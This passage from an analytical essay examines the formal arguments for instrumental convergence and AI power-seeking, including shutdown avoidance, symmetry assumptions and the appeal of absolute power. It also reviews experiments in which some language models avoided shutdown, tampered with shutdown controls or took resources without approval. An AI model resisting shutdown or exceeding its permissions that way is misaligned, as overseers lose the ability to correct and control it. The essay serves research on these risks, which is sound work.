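How far this applies depends on what the negative results were about. Gallow's failure to find a bias toward survival or resources mostly narrows the conclusion, since claims about those biases differ from the claim about having more choices. Turner's result about sequences of actions is closer to the failure in the calculation. The tendency disappeared there even with the symmetry assumption, free options and a single agent, so those assumptions are not sufficient for it. They could still be necessary, in which case the derivations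 would not establish the tendency in real systems where the assumptions are false.

Work from economics has the advantage that nobody designed it to support a thesis about AI. Good proved his theorem about free information in the 1960s and Kreps published his work on flexibility in 1979, long before Omohundro wrote about AI drives, so they could not have been trying to formalize Omohundro's or Bostrom's argument.

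But these results share an argument, even though their authors and motives differ. Good's theorem is a case of option inclusion, and Kreps assumes that larger menus are never worse. Later writers on AI also borrowed from economics and statistics. Omohundro relied on economists' expected utility theorem, and Tarsney's case for the value of information relies on Good's theorem, so counting Good and Tarsney as separate support would count the same proof twice. The older work makes it less likely that people worried about AI invented the value of options, but it gives no reason to think that an AI system could have those options without giving anything up.

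## Whether the result carries over to trained systems

The candidate robust theorem applies to a real AI system only if the system ranks its choices by their outcomes, has a goal that favours no outcome in advance (the symmetry assumption), and can gain access to more outcomes without any added penalty. There is no simple way to look up a neural network's goal, if it has one, so the debate about these conditions relies mostly on what people know about training. Much of that debate is about the symmetry assumption.

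### Helping and robbing an old lady

Thorstad argues that a claim about most permutations of an agent's values implies very little about what the agent will do. An agent acts on the values it has. If it values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut down, even though most permutations of those values would produce an agent that stays on.

He therefore looks for an interpretation that would make the permutations matter. The most natural one is that the arrangement is a matter of luck, and the agent could easily have ended up with one of the others if the designers had trained it slightly differently. Designers who train many such agents should then expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

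Thorstad doubts that the other arrangements of values could so easily have come about. Suppose he meets an old lady who wants to cross the street, and he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who thinks robbing her is mildly good and helping her is terrible. With different parents and genes he might have turned out differently, but it is implausible that he could easily have turned out like that. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 makes some crime the best option in 18 of the 24 permutations, up from one of two, but he is hardly more likely to commit one.

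The example works because upbringing depends on what the outcomes are. Parents discourage robbery because of what it is, so people are not equally likely to hold every possible ordering of outcomes. Training also depends on what the outcomes are. If a developer penalizes a model for ignoring an instruction to stop, the penalty affects how the model treats stopping and similar things, but it does not make every ordering equally likely.

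Thorstad also expects that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, but this is less convincing. His evidence that language models understand morality includes a conversation with GPT-4o about computer scientist Stuart Russell's scenario in which a machine with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. GPT-4o replied that it would not do this, because its goal would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm. The reply is evidence that the model can identify the right answer, but an agent can know the right answer without acting on it. One reply in a conversation is also weak evidence about what a model would do during days of work with real tools.

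### What the designers do not know

The best reply to Thorstad gives up the claim about luck and treats the symmetry assumption as a description of the designers' ignorance, which is how Tarsney introduces it. Suppose someone has hidden a prize behind one of four doors. She had a reason for her choice and would always have made the same one, but we have no idea what the reason was. We should still give a probability of 3/4 to the prize being behind one of the first three doors, even though she could not easily have chosen differently.

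The old lady is not a counterexample to this version, because we know a great deal about how people feel about robbery. The reply works only if designers know much less about what their systems have learned, and there is some evidence that this can happen. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes an experiment in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which required a key. There were more boxes than keys during training, so the rewards did not distinguish between the goal of opening boxes and the goal of collecting keys for their own sake. When the researchers made keys more common than boxes, the agent competently went on collecting keys, although most were now useless.

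Krakovna and Kramar model this kind of ignorance by counting only the goals compatible with training, although *The Veto Variable* points out that this moves the idealization without removing it. Their theorem needs the rewards of unfamiliar states to be interchangeable, and the agent with the keys suggests that they often won't be, because the wrong goal it learned was closely related to the right one. A designer could reasonably be unsure whether such an agent wants keys or boxes but almost certain that it doesn't want to walk into walls. Symmetry is therefore much more plausible among the goals that training left open than among all goals. Shutdown might be among the goals left open or among those ruled out, depending on what the training covered.

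Thorstad expects the open group to shrink as training becomes broader. A simple agent that has seen only keys and boxes may confuse the two, but any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. This seems right for choices that resemble the training data. But greater ability does not always help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that uses one learned model to predict the results of its actions and another to score them. If the scores are systematically wrong, better predictions make the agent better at achieving the wrong goal. Training also seems unlikely to include an opportunity to take control of a country, except in simulation.

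On this reading, how much the theorems add depends on how confident the designers are that training has worked. In the earlier calculation, the agent avoided shutdown with probability 3/4 × (1 − q), where q was the chance that training had made it rank shutdown first. If the designers are 90 per cent sure that it did, the probability is 0.075. With 99 outcomes beyond the hub instead of three, it is 0.099. The result depends almost entirely on the 90 per cent figure, which does not come from any of the theorems.

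A probability of 0.075 would still be far too high for a system that could do enormous harm. Tarsney sees a similarly limited use for instrumental convergence. If agents tend by default to seek power, and it is hard to check before deployment that training has removed this tendency, we should not be extremely confident that a new agent lacks it. He does not argue that the goals of real systems will be random or nearly random, and he considers it possible that their values will predictably make them uninterested in power.

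### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

Even a strong tendency to avoid shutdown is much less than Carlsmith's argument requires. Thorstad thinks the argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue their goals far enough to disempower humanity.

He objects that Turner and colleagues' theorems support a different premise, which he calls Shutdown Avoidance. On this premise, agents whose goals would permanently disempower humanity if achieved would be likely to resist our attempts to shut them down. Carlsmith's argument needs a premise like this to answer the obvious objection that people could just switch a dangerous system off. But the premise only covers agents that already have catastrophic goals, so it cannot show that many agents would pursue such goals.

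Thorstad considers two ways of getting from the theorems to Turner and colleagues' conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others:

- An agent that wants to keep its options open might take as many resources as possible, partly to stop people from using them to close off options. He answers that disempowering people could also remove options, as Gallow argued, and that an agent can value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.
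- Seeking POWER might already amount to seeking power over people. He answers that an agent has POWER when it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted to save the whales could gain POWER by getting a ship, and this need not disempower anyone.

The charge seems right about what Turner and colleagues proved, but the mathematics is not restricted to shutdown. The two branches in the model could represent seizing control of a country and leaving it alone. If seizing control let the agent reach more outcomes with no added downside, the same count would favour it. The argument still needs a reason to believe that it would, since people would resist and the attempt could leave the agent much worse off. Thorstad also accepts that shutdown avoidance would lead to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents thought they had to disempower humanity to avoid being switched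 off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a difficulty for the claim that agents would avoid being shut down. The situations that matter for existential risk are those in which the agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe, and many goals would do badly in a catastrophe. Suppose an agent runs a delivery company and wants to deliver as many parcels as possible. On an ordinary day, this gives it a reason to keep running. But if its plans would wipe out humanity, there would soon be nobody to send or receive parcels, so it would have much less to lose from being switched off. The argument works only if the agent foresees the catastrophe, and it does not apply to an agent that cares only about the digits of pi.

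One could reply that the dangerous agents are the misaligned ones, which would not care what happened to us. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An agent that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. A stronger kind he describes is rapid swamping, in which an agent can achieve so much of some goal that the gain outweighs the badness of disempowering humanity.

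For example, suppose an agent values disempowering humanity at −1,000 and each paperclip at 0.001. Anything over a million paperclips then outweighs the harm. If the total value of paperclips could never exceed 500, no number of paperclips would outweigh it. Rapid swamping therefore depends on whether the value of the goal levels off and on how large the harm is by comparison. Training may produce agents for which the goal outweighs the harm, but the theorems do not show that it will.

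### When absolute power is within reach

Tarsney's argument about absolute power bears more directly on how far an agent would go. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximizer with absolute power can bring about its favourite outcome, so no other situation could be better for it. This is an extreme case of option inclusion, which does not need the symmetry assumption, so the argument about the old lady does not affect it.

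No real agent is likely to have absolute power. But being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is nearly as good, because the value of a situation changes continuously with the lotteries it makes available. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximizers, unless they can already expect something very desirable without it or seeking it has very large downsides.

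A simple gamble shows how these exceptions work. Let an agent's best outcome have a utility of 1 and its worst 0, and let v be the utility it expects if it leaves things as they are. It could instead try to take near-absolute power. It succeeds with probability s and then gets roughly its best outcome, and if it fails it gets its worst. The attempt is worthwhile when

s > v.

An agent with v = 0.2 would try if its chance of success were above 20 per cent, while one with v = 0.95 would need a chance above 95 per cent. If the attempt also lowers the agent's payoff by c whether or not it succeeds, the condition becomes s − c > v. So an agent that is content with most outcomes would rarely take the gamble, while one that regards nearly every outcome as worthless might take it at poor odds.

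The result therefore matters most if some agent has a good chance of success. In a world like the present one, Tarsney argues, even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. Instrumental convergence might then be little help in predicting what agents would do. Someone who accepts his argument still has to estimate how capable the first such agent would be compared with everyone who might stop it, which is not a question about its goals.

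Tarsney also mentions that absolute power is arguably impossible if we describe outcomes in enough detail. This could matter a great deal for systems with some concern for people. Suppose an agent's favourite outcome is one in which people run their own affairs and no machine has ever taken control from them. The agent cannot reach that outcome by taking control. The formal model leaves out such preferences, but if we count the agent's objection to taking control as part of c, a strong enough objection would rule out the attempt however likely it was to succeed.

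An agent can have even absolute power in this sense without taking power away from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all willing to accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each could bring about any possible order, so they all have absolute power at once. He thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not give way, but he leaves the formal question open.

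His argument is probably the best formal support for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because it doesn't have to assume that an agent's goals are random to explain why the agent might go to extremes. But it applies only to an expected-utility maximizer that has a real chance of overpowering everyone else and no strong objection to doing so.

### Experiments on language models

Experiments on trained systems could provide a different kind of evidence from the theorems, which contain no observations of such systems. One of the most carefully controlled experiments, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), gave ten language models office tasks that each had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was short of money, and the model could either request more or take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the model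 had to submit some analyses before its virtual machine shut down, and it could tamper with the shutdown controls.

Each of the seven tasks had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

The differences between versions are more informative than the total. When company policy forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure could not succeed, they took it in 37 of 210. In two other versions, the policy allowed the shortcut, and models took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it did not help with the task. Describing the task as critical made no difference.

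So the shortcut's usefulness seems to have influenced what the models did, which gives some support to the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. But even with the official procedure blocked, the models did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, though in some of those they may have failed to find a way to take it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also note that the behaviour does not by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. A shortcut that helps with one assigned task need not help with many different goals. The main rival explanation is that models misunderstand their instructions or repeat associations from training. The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts counts against it but does not rule it out.

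Unclear instructions can have a large effect on whether models avoid shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the three models they tested stopped avoiding shutdown when the instructions also explained how to shut down.

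Experiments like these can go wrong because of a confusing prompt or a faulty script, but neither can affect a theorem. The theorems can be misleading because they assume symmetric goals or optimal choice, which the experiments don't assume. The experiments and the theorems therefore seem less likely to share a flaw than several theorems do, and in the earlier Bayesian calculation the chance of a shared flaw limited the value of agreement.

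The thesis could still influence both, because language models learn from text, including text that predicts AI systems will resist shutdown and acquire resources. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such text by training fairly small models from scratch on different data. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, that would serve many goals.

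| Training data | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added text covered situations like those in the main questions but not the held-out ones. Text about misaligned AI had no effect on the held-out questions, so its influence may be quite narrow. The filter also removed much more than discussions of instrumental convergence, including science fiction about evil machines. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so the figure for ordinary text is not evidence of a preference for power. But the results show that training on text about AI can change how often a model picks such actions. A model that resists shutdown might therefore be imitating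 a prediction, in which case its behaviour would be poor evidence that the reasoning behind the prediction is correct.

Experimenters have usually read the same literature. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when trainers unknowingly prompted a chimpanzee called Nim to make the signs they hoped to see. They argue that many AI experiments give a model conflicting instructions inside a fictional story, with an unethical action as the obvious way out. They suggest repeating the same structure with a harmless subject, such as which of two desserts to recommend, to test whether the conflict alone explains the result.

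Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues avoid some of these problems, since their prompts do not mention the shortcut and they compare matched versions of each task. But they built every task around a shortcut, so their 5.1 per cent figure does not estimate how often such opportunities arise or how often models take them in ordinary use. Repeating their comparison between useful and useless shortcuts with capable models trained on very little text about AI would help. If those models also took the shortcut mainly when it was useful, imitation would be a much less plausible explanation.
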